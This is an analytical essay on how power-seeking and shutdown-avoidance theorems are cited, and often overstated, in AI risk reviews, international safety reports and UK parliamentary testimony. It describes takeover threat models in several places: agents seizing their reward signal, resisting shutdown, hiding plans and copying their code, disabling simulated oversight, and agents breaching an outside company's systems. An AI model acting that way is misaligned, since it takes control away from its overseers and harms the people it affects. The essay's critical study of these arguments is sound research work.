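Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) relies much more on theorems. The review, written for the research group AI Impacts, assesses the strength of the evidence for each part of the argument but doesn't estimate a probability. Its main text cites three of the power-seeking papers: the 2021 theorem, Turner and Tadepalli's extension, and Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents. Hadshar introduces them as "formal proofs that the instrumental convergence thesis holds for various kinds of AI systems".

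The proofs matter more in this review because Hadshar found little other evidence of power-seeking. That evidence consisted of some demonstrations in toy environments and answers from language models that suggested they wanted power, though Hadshar points out that the models may only have been imitating their training data. Without the proofs, the conclusion that the formal and theoretical case is "relatively strong" would depend mainly on Bostrom's informal argument, which Hadshar calls simple and intuitively plausible. The case about badly specified goals would lose much less, because Hadshar also supports it with a database of more than 70 real examples.

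The review also contains a figure that is easy to misuse. One of the six researchers Hadshar interviewed gave theoretical or conceptual arguments a weight of about 60 per cent and empirical examples 40 per cent, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". The 60 per cent covers conceptual arguments of every kind, so it is not a weight for theorems alone. The bibliography identifies the researcher as Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote one of the three papers, so a document that cited both her theorem and her opinion of theory would not have two independent sources. Hadshar acknowledges that none of the six interviewees was sceptical of existential risk from AI.

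Both surveys describe the evidence as of 2023. Hadshar reported that there were no public examples of AI systems seeking power in this way, but repeating that claim today requires newer evidence.

### What two warnings from 2026 rest on

Some recent estimates have no premises that a theorem could support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the following five years. Over three rounds in late 2025, the study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

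The risk with the highest average severity was AI systems having dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design. The experts gave this risk a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10 per cent. They still gave five risks a chance of more than 10 per cent if pragmatic safeguards were in place.

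Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as a summary of what experts believe. Some experts might have given higher numbers because a power-seeking theorem persuaded them, and others might have given lower ones after reading Thorstad, but the average doesn't show either effect. Deleting a citation from the study would leave all the numbers unchanged. The place to look for evidence that theory influenced the estimates is the experts' written reasons, some of which the researchers published.

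The 21.5 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent are also estimates of different events, so the gap doesn't mean the experts were four times as worried. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, caused by either misaligned systems or people misusing AI. Carlsmith's fourth premise alone requires ten times as much financial damage, and his conclusion requires humanity to lose power permanently.

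*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback, gave a more direct warning in November 2026, telling an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

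This is a claim about what training does to real models, and the reported reasoning doesn't appeal to a theorem. The goal-misspecification theorems are relevant, but they cannot establish that models are learning to game their grading, let alone that this will lead to a takeover within three years. Experiments on reward-seeking test the first claim much more directly. A writer who quotes Christiano should not add "as mathematical results have shown".

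### Common faults in citing formal results

One mistake is to use the same theorem to raise the probabilities of two premises. This is easy to do with Carlsmith's argument because he words the premises differently in different places. In his abstract, premise 3 is only that aligned systems will be harder to build than misaligned ones, and power-seeking first appears in premise 4. In the full version, premise 3 is about systems that would seek power. Thorstad notes that writers appeal to instrumental convergence in support of both premises.

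Suppose a writer raises the probabilities of both premise 3 and premise 4 because a theorem suggests that agents with many different goals would seek power. This counts the theorem twice, because the probability of premise 4 already assumes that premise 3 is true. The theorem would also justify raising premise 4 only if it added something new, such as a reason to expect the power-seeking to cause great damage, and the power-seeking theorems don't address damage. Carlsmith avoids the problem because his reasons for premise 4 are about careless developers and missed warnings.

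In other documents, citations that seem to lead to a proof end in an informal paper. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the claim that AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith cites Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for his central hypothesis, and he takes his list of useful goals from Bostrom, who followed Omohundro. None of these sources proves a theorem about power-seeking, and the footnotes that cite Turner and colleagues do so only as further reading. A writer who traces these citations should cite Omohundro or Bostrom for the idea, and cite a theorem only for what it adds.

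Conversely, a writer may cite a mathematical paper for something other than its mathematics. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses a model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. A robot certain of its goal generally has a reason to disable the switch, but one unsure what the person wants can have a reason not to. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the paper only for Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it no longer exists. Hadshar cites it as a demonstration of trained agents seeking power in toy environments, although the paper involves no trained agents. Neither mentions that the result depends on how certain the robot is.

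A writer can also make a source sound more conclusive by describing it differently. Carlsmith accurately calls Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* a categorisation, but Hadshar lists it among "theoretical demonstrations" that AI systems will exploit badly specified goals. Hadshar notes in the same sentence that the demonstrations hold "given certain model assumptions", but doesn't specify the assumptions there.

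The most serious fault is to quote a conditional result without its conditions. Hadshar writes that Krakovna and Kramar "show that agents which learn a goal are likely to engage in power-seeking". This leaves out their assumption about how likely each goal is and replaces avoiding shutdown with the much broader idea of seeking power. A more accurate sentence would be: "Krakovna and Kramar show that, if all the goals compatible with its training are equally likely, an agent in an unfamiliar situation will probably avoid being shut down."

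## Checking an international assessment for the assumptions behind its mathematics

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, so a reader can remove a theorem from his argument and see which probabilities it supported. International scientific assessments rarely include such probabilities. They usually summarize a theorem in a few sentences, which officials may then quote in their own documents. To check the theorem's influence, a reader has to compare those sentences with the papers they cite.

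The International AI Safety Report is a good place to practise because it summarised much the same theorems twice and then left them out. The project, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. For the first edition, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel. An interim report came out in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and another in 2026. The sections on loss of control contain two paragraphs about mathematical models in 2024, two in 2025 and none in 2026.

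### The interim report of May 2024

According to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), "some mathematical findings suggest" that future AI agents could act in ways that make them harder for people to control, but "as yet it is unclear" how far the findings apply to real systems. Several more specific claims follow, with numbered citations.

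Seven of the works behind those numbers are part of the formal research or close to it. Five are the two papers by Turner and his co-authors, Krakovna and Kramar's result, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about reward signals, and *The Off-Switch Game*. The other two concern tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that supplies its reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to determine when an agent has an incentive to tamper, and Ramana Kumar and colleagues' *REALab* is a simulated environment for studying the problem. The report also cites Gallow as a critic, two experimental studies, and a largely conceptual paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues.

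| Claim in the interim report | Works cited |
|---|---|
| Many idealised agents that plan well would hinder people who try to interfere with their goals | Cohen, Hutter and Osborne; Everitt and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues; *The Off-Switch Game* |
| Many such agents could tend to seek power by accumulating resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding deactivation | Cohen, Hutter and Osborne; Everitt and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues; Krakovna and Kramar; Turner and colleagues; Turner and Tadepalli |
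| Most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal | The same six |
| Pursuing a random goal does not imply all of these behaviours | Gallow |
| One mathematical finding and some early experiments weakly support the behaviours in more realistic circumstances | Krakovna and Kramar; the two experimental studies; Ngo and colleagues |

The claim about seeking power names three behaviours and cites the same six works for all of them, so readers are likely to assume, wrongly, that each work covers each behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that agents accumulate resources. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne come closer to addressing interference with oversight, but they give an argument rather than a theorem. *The Off-Switch Game* only partly fits the claim about hindering people, because a robot that is unsure what people want can have a reason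 to leave the switch alone.

The word "many" is also easy to misread. The power-seeking theorems are about the number of reward functions, but a reader could take "many such AI agents" to mean a share of the machines that companies might build.

The caveat about random goals gives readers a useful warning, but it describes the research inaccurately. According to the report, most of the research assumes that developers train a system "using a randomly chosen goal". This does not fit at least four of the six works:

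- Turner and colleagues do not model training at all, and their "most" is a count.
- Turner and Tadepalli also count settings without assuming that anyone chooses them at random.
- Krakovna and Kramar let designers choose the training reward. Chance enters only afterwards, when the agent learns one of the goals that fit its training.
- Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent receives rewards that its designers chose on purpose, and its problem is working out what those rewards depend on.

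The mistake matters because readers who know that developers do not pick training goals at random might conclude that the research has little to do with real systems. Krakovna and Kramar's result allows for deliberate choice of the training reward, so a critic has to dispute their assumption about what the agent learns from that reward.

The interim report cites the same paper on both sides of the argument, once among the works that assume a random goal and again as the "one mathematical finding" that applies in more realistic circumstances. Both descriptions are partly true, because the paper assumes a goal chosen at random from a restricted set. A reader who looked up only one of the citations would get a misleading impression of the paper.

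The report is otherwise well hedged. It calls the more realistic support weak and cites a philosopher who disputes part of the claim. The box of key points at the start of the loss-of-control section says that experts disagree and have no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control. But it mentions neither the mathematics nor the caveats, so an official who read only the box would not learn that theorems were part of that dispute.

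### What changed in January 2025

The January 2025 report has a more precise summary. It says some mathematical models suggest that, for sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems, "most possible ways to generalise from training inputs" would lead to control-undermining or otherwise "power-seeking" behaviour. The sentence cites only Krakovna and Kramar, which was reference 497 in the interim report and is 623 here, so readers comparing editions have to match references by title.

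The phrase about ways to generalise is close to what the paper proves about goals that fit an agent's training. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and "for simplicity" they treat a goal as equivalent to a reward function. Their count therefore excludes any system that generalises from its training without acquiring something like a reward function.

The term "control-undermining" is broader than what the proof supports. In the model, one action leads to shutdown with certainty, and the theorem groups all the other actions together. A robot that drives past its off switch on the way to the kitchen therefore counts the same as one that smashes the switch. The model also includes no person who wants to turn the robot off. The paper's title and abstract encourage the broader reading by using "power-seeking" for a result about avoiding shutdown.

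The January report then explains the intuition that most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer's control, because the overseer might interfere, so the system has an incentive to evade that control. The argument is sensible, but it is not an informal version of Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which relies on swapping the rewards of shutdown and other states. It is closer to *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a person can interfere. The interim report cited that paper in its discussion of the mathematics, but the January report does not.

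The summary ends with the claim that if training gives a capable system the "wrong goals", those goals will "disproportionately lead to control-undermining behaviour". The theorem counts every goal that fits the training, including harmless ones and the one the designers intended. A claim about wrong goals in particular therefore needs a separate argument.

#### Five papers presented as one finding

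After citing Krakovna and Kramar, the January report adds that "a number of papers include closely related results" and cites four more. The five papers differ in what they assume about goals, what the agent does, and whether the model contains anyone the agent could act against.

| Paper | What the agent does | Who is there to resist? | Are all the goals equally likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and Kramar | Takes some action other than shutting down | Nobody | Yes, when they turn the count into a probability |
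| Turner and colleagues | Avoids ending up in any one particular state, such as shutdown | Nobody | No such assumption; the result is a count |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Chooses the options that more settings favour | Nobody, in the main theorem | No such assumption; the result is a count |
| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | Takes control of its reward signal | People who try to intervene | No such assumption; the agent is unsure what its reward depends on |
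| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Maximises an incomplete proxy | Nobody in the main theorem; in one remedy, a person who can switch the robot off | No such assumption; the proxy is fixed |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper fits the description worst. In their theorem, the robot causes the loss of things people value without evading anyone. For the remedy that relies on human correction, they have to assume that the robot leaves the off switch alone, so the paper cannot be evidence for control-undermining behaviour.

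The five citations also provide less support than they appear to. Krakovna and Kramar apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which extends the work of Turner and colleagues, so these three papers develop a single line of argument. If counting goals turned out to be the wrong way to predict behaviour, all three would lose most of their value as evidence. The other two papers would be unaffected, but they support different conclusions.

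The January report cites another mathematical paper as a source of observed examples. Skalse and colleagues' paper on reward hacking is among the citations for "numerous recorded examples" of misalignment, and the report cites it again, with other sources, for observed cases of goal misspecification. The paper's main contributions are a definition and proofs about which proxies could mislead an agent. Searching the report only for the word "mathematical" would miss these citations.

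#### The two warnings

The January report follows its summary with a paragraph of limitations. The findings "do not directly imply" that control-undermining behaviour is likely in practice. For simplicity, some key models "wrongly assume" that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. More fundamentally, many models use concepts such as an AI system's "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly in general-purpose models.

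The warning about equal likelihood cites only Krakovna and Kramar, and it is correct for them, since they call the assumption a simplification. But the report refers to "some key mathematical models" without naming any, so readers may apply the warning to all five papers. The warning also follows a sentence about "most possible ways to generalise", which counts the ways and doesn't need to assume they are equally likely.

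"Wrongly" could also mislead. Training almost certainly does not make every compatible goal equally likely, but we can't tell from this alone whether the theorem overstates or understates the danger. Someone who lowers an estimate because of the phrase "wrongly assume" has also judged that the theorem is more likely to overstate it.

The warning about goals is the more serious one for Krakovna and Kramar, whose first listed assumption is that the agent learns a goal. Their theorem counts possible goals, so it doesn't apply without that assumption. The warning matters less for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who give their robot an explicit objective to maximise.

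The January passage omits two of the interim report's reservations: Gallow's objection that random goals do not imply all of the behaviours, and the point that developers can influence which goals a system acquires. It handles the mathematics better than the interim report did, but gives readers less of the case against applying it.

### The 2026 edition drops the mathematical models

The loss-of-control section of the 2026 edition has no passage on mathematical models. It considers whether AI systems will have the capabilities to undermine human control, whether they will have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. The theorems would belong under propensity, but the section instead briefly explains goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation there and illustrates each with one experiment. Elsewhere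 in the section, most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, such as those in which models disabled simulated oversight.

The assessment's only remaining reference to formal research is in its list of possible remedies, which includes work on "formalising core mechanisms such as goal misgeneralisation" to guide better training and evaluation. This edition presents formal work as a tool for making future systems safer, whereas earlier editions presented it as a reason for concern about them.

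The section gives no reason for leaving out the theorems. The writers may have thought that experiments on actual models were more useful to policymakers. In January 2025, they suggested that experiments might either validate the mathematical models or cast doubt on them. The 2026 edition describes many more experiments but doesn't return to that question. A document therefore shouldn't cite the omission as a rejection of the theorems, or the new experiments as confirmation of them.

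The 2026 edition still includes the conclusion that the theorems used to support. It states that a misaligned system "might provide false information, conceal undesirable actions, or resist shutdown" to keep pursuing its goal. This is essentially Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, without a citation. "Might" is a fair word for this kind of argument. A writer who quotes the sentence should not describe it as a mathematical result, even though earlier editions discussed shutdown avoidance in those terms.

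The move to experiments has not settled how training generalises either. According to the edition, there is still "insufficient evidence" to determine whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would scale and generalise to loss of control. Krakovna and Kramar dealt with a similar gap by assuming that all compatible goals were equally likely. The experiments avoid that assumption, but they do not show how models would behave in untested situations.

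The 2026 edition keeps results and their conditions together better than the earlier editions did. Its heading "Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory settings" includes two of the conditions, "simulated" and "laboratory", so anyone who copies the heading copies them too. The earlier editions put claims about mathematical models and most of their conditions in separate paragraphs.

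### The Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who describe it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. Its section on assessing loss-of-control risk uses no power-seeking theorem. The section recommends tracking specific capabilities and tendencies, including resistance to shutdown and self-replication, and cites recent experiments on both. It describes the results as early evidence about components of the risk and says they do not show that current systems could cause full loss of control.

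They also acknowledge that assessing this risk is still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". A prediction needs some argument that connects observed behaviour to future behaviour. The theorems were supposed to provide that argument, and the consensus does not offer a replacement. It does ask evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task and the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to a safety risk. Writers who cite theorems would do well to follow the same rule.

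The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, warned at the release that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He pointed to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" and did not mention a theorem. A news summary would probably leave out a theorem even if the report cited one, so anyone citing the panel for or against the mathematics would need to search the full text.

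In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for loss of control: the AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment gives it the opportunity. These closely match the three factors in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio argues in the release that all three occurred together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

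The incident is direct evidence that agents can act against their developers' intentions. It cannot confirm a theorem about the proportion of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown, because one case can't establish a proportion. The panel's more immediate interpretation of the incident is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious interpretation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and only this interpretation is relevant to the premise that the theorems support.

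The brief affects how writers should use the 2026 edition, which stated that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now finds that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today. But the two documents define loss of control differently. The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, while the panel requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people managed to stop could meet the panel's definition but not the 2026 edition's, so a document that quotes both should give both definitions.

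These bodies also share contributors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio chaired the interim report, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-chairs the UN panel. Sören Mindermann, the interim report's scientific lead, and Stephen Casper, a member of its writing group, are both lead writers of the consensus. The consensus also cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its claims about loss of control. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that the three documents may rely on much of the same expertise when they make the same point.

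### Which assumptions each edition mentions

Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion lists six assumptions, which the table below uses as a checklist. The table combines one of them, that the model is finite, with the agent's optimality, and adds two features of the model that affect what the result means. A condition is "stated" if a reader could learn of it from the passage, "implied" if the wording only hints at it, and "missing" otherwise.

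| Scope condition | Interim report, 2024 | January 2025 report | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned a goal | Stated: "goal-directed" agents | Stated, with a warning that researchers do not understand goals well | Stated: a misaligned system has goals |
| It pursues the goal optimally, in a finite model | Implied: "idealised" agents with advanced planning | Implied: "sufficiently capable" systems | Missing |
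| Every goal that fits the training is equally likely | Implied: a "randomly chosen goal", which misdescribes the assumption | Stated, as a limitation | Missing |
| It gives great weight to the distant future | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| No outcome has a negative reward | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| It is in a new situation and cannot return to any state from its training | Missing | Implied: the system has to "generalise" | Missing |
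| It has several places to settle other than shutdown | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| The model contains no overseer | Missing; the wording suggests that there is one | Missing; the explanation introduces one | Missing |

The last column refers to the sentence about a misaligned system that might resist shutdown. The gaps in that column are not faults in the same way, because the 2026 edition doesn't present the sentence as the result of a theorem. A later document that cited Krakovna and Kramar for it would also need to state the missing conditions.

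Some of the gaps in the other columns are harmless in a document for general readers. Few ministers, for example, need to know that a model has finitely many states. But the result can depend on a condition that sounds technical, such as the one about negative rewards.

The robot can enter the cupboard and shut down, or settle in one of three rooms. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, it collects the cupboard's reward once and a room's reward every minute. With a discount rate of 0.9, a room is worth ten times its reward. If the four places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, the cupboard is worth at most 4. The best room is worth at least 30, because at least one room has a reward of 3 or more. The robot therefore chooses a room over shutting down in all 24 possible assignments.

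If the four rewards are instead −1, −2, −3 and −4, the robot loses at most 4 points by shutting down, and it loses them only once. Staying in the best room loses at least 1 point every minute, or at least 10 in total. The robot therefore shuts down in all 24 assignments, even when the cupboard has the lowest reward.

In effect, the condition assumes that no outcome is worse for the agent than the zero reward it gets for ever after shutting down. Designers sometimes break this condition, for example by subtracting a point for every minute a task takes, so that the agent finishes quickly. The claim that "most goals favour avoiding shutdown" therefore depends on a condition that none of the three editions mentions. Penalties would not necessarily make a real AI system safe, however, since such an agent might do something harmful to finish sooner.

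### A sentence that keeps its conditions

The January report's sentence about "most possible ways to generalise" is the one that other documents are most likely to quote, because it sounds like a complete finding. Its limitations are in the next paragraph, where a quotation can easily leave them behind. A version that keeps the important conditions could read:

Krakovna and Kramar prove a result about a simplified agent that has learned a goal, pursues it perfectly, cares about the distant future and gives no outcome a negative score. If the agent enters a situation unconnected to its training, where it can shut down or carry on in several ways, most of the goals that fit its training would lead it to avoid shutting down. If those goals were all equally likely, the agent would probably avoid shutdown, but researchers do not know which goals training tends to produce.

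This version is more than twice as long as the original, but a reader who copies any one of its sentences will still have a reasonably accurate claim. "Prove" replaces "suggest" because the mathematics is certain once the conditions hold. The remaining uncertainty is about what training does, and it is now stated at the end. "Avoid shutting down" replaces the broader claim about undermining control, and naming the paper shows that the claim concerns one result, not five.

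A writer with room for only one sentence should keep the conditions most likely to fail in practice. For a reader interested in current AI agents, those conditions are that the agent has learned a definite goal and that every compatible goal is equally likely. The remaining conditions can go in a note, along with the theorem number so that readers don't have to search the paper for the result.

The other four papers need separate sentences. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, for instance, supports a claim about agents that might seize control of their rewards, and its six assumptions differ from those in the quotation above. If a document has no space to describe the papers separately, citing one accurately is better than citing five for a claim that most of them do not make.

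### How the IPCC labels its findings

For decades, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has also had to summarise model-dependent results for readers who cannot check them. Since 2010, it has asked its authors to describe uncertainty using terms from fixed scales.

Authors express confidence on one scale, from "very low" to "very high", by judging how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. When they can quantify the uncertainty, they can also express likelihood on a separate scale with numerical definitions. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. The two scales can appear together. In 2021, the IPCC stated with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely cause between 2.5 and 4°C of warming in the long run.

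The International AI Safety Report's passages on mathematical models have nothing equivalent. They use "some", "suggest", "may" and "weakly" to signal caution but do not define these words, so readers could weigh them very differently. The editions do describe how much experts disagree about loss of control. The January report, for example, notes that some consider it implausible, some consider it likely and others think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. In the IPCC's terms, this is low agreement, but it applies to the whole risk rather than to the theorems.

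Adding a single confidence term to the mathematical claim would not solve the problem. Very high confidence would be reasonable because the proof is certain, but a hurried reader might assume that it also applied to a prediction about real AI systems. Someone who doubted the prediction might instead choose "low confidence", which would make the proof look uncertain.

For findings that depend on other findings, the IPCC's guidance has a better solution, advising authors to consider assessing their certainty in the condition separately from their certainty in what follows from it. For Krakovna and Kramar's result, this would give two statements. The first is that, if the conditions hold, most compatible goals provably favour avoiding shutdown. The second is that confidence about whether the conditions hold for the AI agents that companies deploy is low, because evidence is limited and researchers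 disagree.

Anyone attaching a likelihood term to the prediction itself would then first have to estimate how probable the different goals are. Under the guidance, authors should also record how they arrived at each judgement, so anyone writing an AI assessment would have to explain why they had low confidence in a particular condition. A government that commissioned research to raise that confidence would know which condition to investigate.

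## Following a formal result into hearings, briefings and law

Readers of an international assessment can use its footnotes to look up the papers behind a sentence, but oral evidence at a hearing usually has no footnotes. Witnesses answer whatever the members ask, and their answers may reappear in a committee's report, a newspaper or the case for a new law. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 paper on agents that seize their own reward signal is a useful example, because two of its three authors gave evidence to the UK Parliament the following January.

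### The dog and the treat cupboard

Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student there, were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records the 54 questions in their session on 25 January. Neither witness named the paper, cited a theorem or listed its assumptions.

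Osborne used the first of two stories about dogs to explain that AI pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". In Paris in 1908, he said, a dog rescued a child from the Seine and received a piece of steak. It then began patrolling the banks and pushing children in so that it could rescue them.

Cohen told the second story at question 28, when the MP Tracey Crouch asked about the risks that AI systems pose to their users. He answered that superhuman AI carries a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". In his story, a dog trained with treats learns to do whatever earns them, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. A bear trained in the woods would probably take the bag of treats by force.

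The two stories illustrate different problems. The Paris dog's owners rewarded the wrong thing and might have solved the problem by rewarding something else. Choosing a better trick to reward would not help Cohen's dog owner, because the dog could still take the treats from the cupboard. An MP who took the stories as one warning could wrongly conclude that choosing goals carefully solves both problems.

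Cohen then said that developers' long-term training of AI is broadly similar to animal training. If an AI could gain power in the world and interfere with its feedback, he said, doing so would be "what its algorithm tells it to do". In his account, once the AI had taken over, it would use as much energy as it could to secure its control, leaving none for people.

"Could kill everyone" is more cautious than the claim in Cohen's popular article with Hutter that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would likely be incompatible with human survival. The rest of the answer is also conditional, since it describes what an AI would do if it could take over.

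### What happened to the six assumptions

The table compares the paper's assumptions with what Cohen said at the hearing. "Implied" means he relied on the assumption, or something close to it, without stating it. "Lost" means nothing in the session corresponds to the assumption.

| Assumption in the paper | Closest words at the hearing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person | Superhuman AI would do almost any task better than people (question 25) | Implied |
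| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | None | Lost |
| 3. It has no strong bias against the idea that the reward signal itself is what counts | The dog and the bear want treats from the start (question 28) | Implied |
| 4. It can test that idea cheaply | None | Lost |
| 5. It can probably achieve whatever theory does not rule out | Apart from physical limits, nothing limits what AI could come to understand (question 43) | Implied |
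| 6. It can probably beat weaker agents | AI could be as good at "outfoxing us geopolitically" as it is at games (question 41) | Spoken |

Both omitted assumptions are about how the agent learns what its reward depends on. In his essay the year before, Cohen had given each a substantial chance of failing, but the MPs heard nothing about either.

The dog analogy makes this omission hard to notice. The agent in the paper needs an experiment to learn whether the signal itself is what counts, whereas a dog already knows that it wants the treat. The analogy therefore starts after the agent has settled the question, so a listener has no reason to ask what would happen if the agent never ran the experiment.

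Cohen also used the word "monomaniacally" to describe how a very intelligent system would pursue positive feedback. The conclusion that people would be left without energy depends on what that word implies, which is an agent that has no competing goal and never considers its reward secure enough. An MP could easily have taken the word as emphasis and missed that the argument depends on it.

The Committee also published two written submissions from the witnesses, GAI0046 and GAI0116. The MPs' questions show that the written evidence covered the economic benefits of AI as well as "catastrophic" and "existential" risk. The table covers only what the witnesses said aloud, so a claim that they never gave Parliament their assumptions would need to be checked against both submissions.

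### The limit to long-term planning agents

Crouch understood Cohen to mean that nobody could reduce the risk. Cohen corrected her at once, saying that his argument did not apply to all AI. He did not expect systems that only make predictions, including those that imitate people, to behave this way. He said the danger came from a subclass, "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world".

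Cohen volunteered this scope condition, the most useful one in the session. It matches the paper's assumption that the agent plans far ahead, and legislators can use it to decide which systems to ask about. He suggested that they regulate the design of the algorithms that produce such agents, because inspecting the inside of a finished model was less likely to work.

At question 35, the MP Stephen Metcalfe asked whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that they could today. But he said a system much smarter than people would presumably avoid raising the alarm while people could still shut it down, and it might copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this unrealistic and moved on. Citing a power-seeking theorem would not have settled their disagreement, because the models used to prove such theorems contain no person from whom an agent could hide its plans.

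Cohen also told Metcalfe that running a system through "a bunch of tests" would not do much to show whether it would do something truly catastrophic. If he is right, this is a problem for laws that rely on testing.

### The comparison with CERN

Cohen made the strongest claim about the research at question 41. The MP Aaron Bell had compared fears about AI with the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might accidentally end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at the CERN worry and dismissed it, but that after looking closely at AI they had concluded that these algorithms "would in fact behave in this way" if they planned much more effectively.

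In this answer, Cohen kept only one of the conditions, better planning, and presented a paper's conclusion as a finding by "academics" in general. He named no study, and the argument he had given at question 28 was the one in his own paper with Osborne and Hutter. A listener would probably think that independent researchers had confirmed the danger. Peer reviewers had accepted the paper, but acceptance does not establish that its assumptions hold for future machines, and critics have disputed the inference from its six assumptions to everyone's death. Three questions later, Cohen referred more carefully to "many of the leading academics".

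Osborne had already endorsed everything Cohen had said to the MPs, but their agreement on this argument was not independent, because they had co-written the 2022 paper behind it. At question 45, Osborne gave his own, different reason for thinking the bleak scenario realistic. He argued that AI is an attempt to bottle what allowed humans to change the face of the earth, so it could endanger people as people had endangered the dodo. Someone who rejected all six of the paper's assumptions could still accept that analogy.

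Bell had asked how realistic the danger was. Cohen didn't give the MPs a probability, though his essay had estimated a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. He answered "yes" when asked whether it could be a problem within 30 years. Later he said there was a small chance of seeing something like this in five years and a chance of not seeing it for another 60.

### What the Committee and the press kept

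The Committee, which had by then added "Innovation" to its name, published an interim report that August. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists twelve challenges for policymakers, the last of which is the "existential challenge". The passage on it keeps two pieces of the January evidence:

- Osborne thought that predictions of existential risk could come true, and that the international framework for nuclear weapons might be a model for managing it.
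- Cohen imagined a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that killed everyone if pressed. If every country understood this, none would race to reach it.

Both are about how countries might cooperate once they agree that the danger is real. The passage leaves out Cohen's reason for believing in the danger, and mentions neither the treat cupboard nor the restriction to long-term planning agents. A minister who read it would learn that two Oxford researchers were worried, but not about which systems.

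The passage then gives sceptical opinions. The government's white paper had called existential risks "high impact but low probability", and Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, had warned that the subject crowds out other discussion. Neither opinion addresses the argument about reward, and without that argument readers can only weigh one group's opinions against another's.

In an earlier chapter, the Committee concludes that AI should not be seen as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Cohen's argument requires a machine that makes its own plans, but not a sentient one. The Committee's conclusion follows a discussion of the limits of current tools, in which it quotes Osborne's remark that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". Osborne was describing the systems of early 2023, while Cohen was describing future ones, and the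 Committee's conclusion doesn't distinguish between the two.

A small transcription error also seems to have reached the interim report. The transcript quotes Osborne as saying that generative AI can "use tech" in place of a person. He was talking about systems that produce text, so "tech" is probably a mishearing of "text", but the interim report quotes the phrase as a broad definition of foundation models. At question 29, the transcript also has Cohen describing someone "training a human to imitate AI", which reverses his meaning. Writers who quote a hearing should check the recording when a sentence doesn't make sense.

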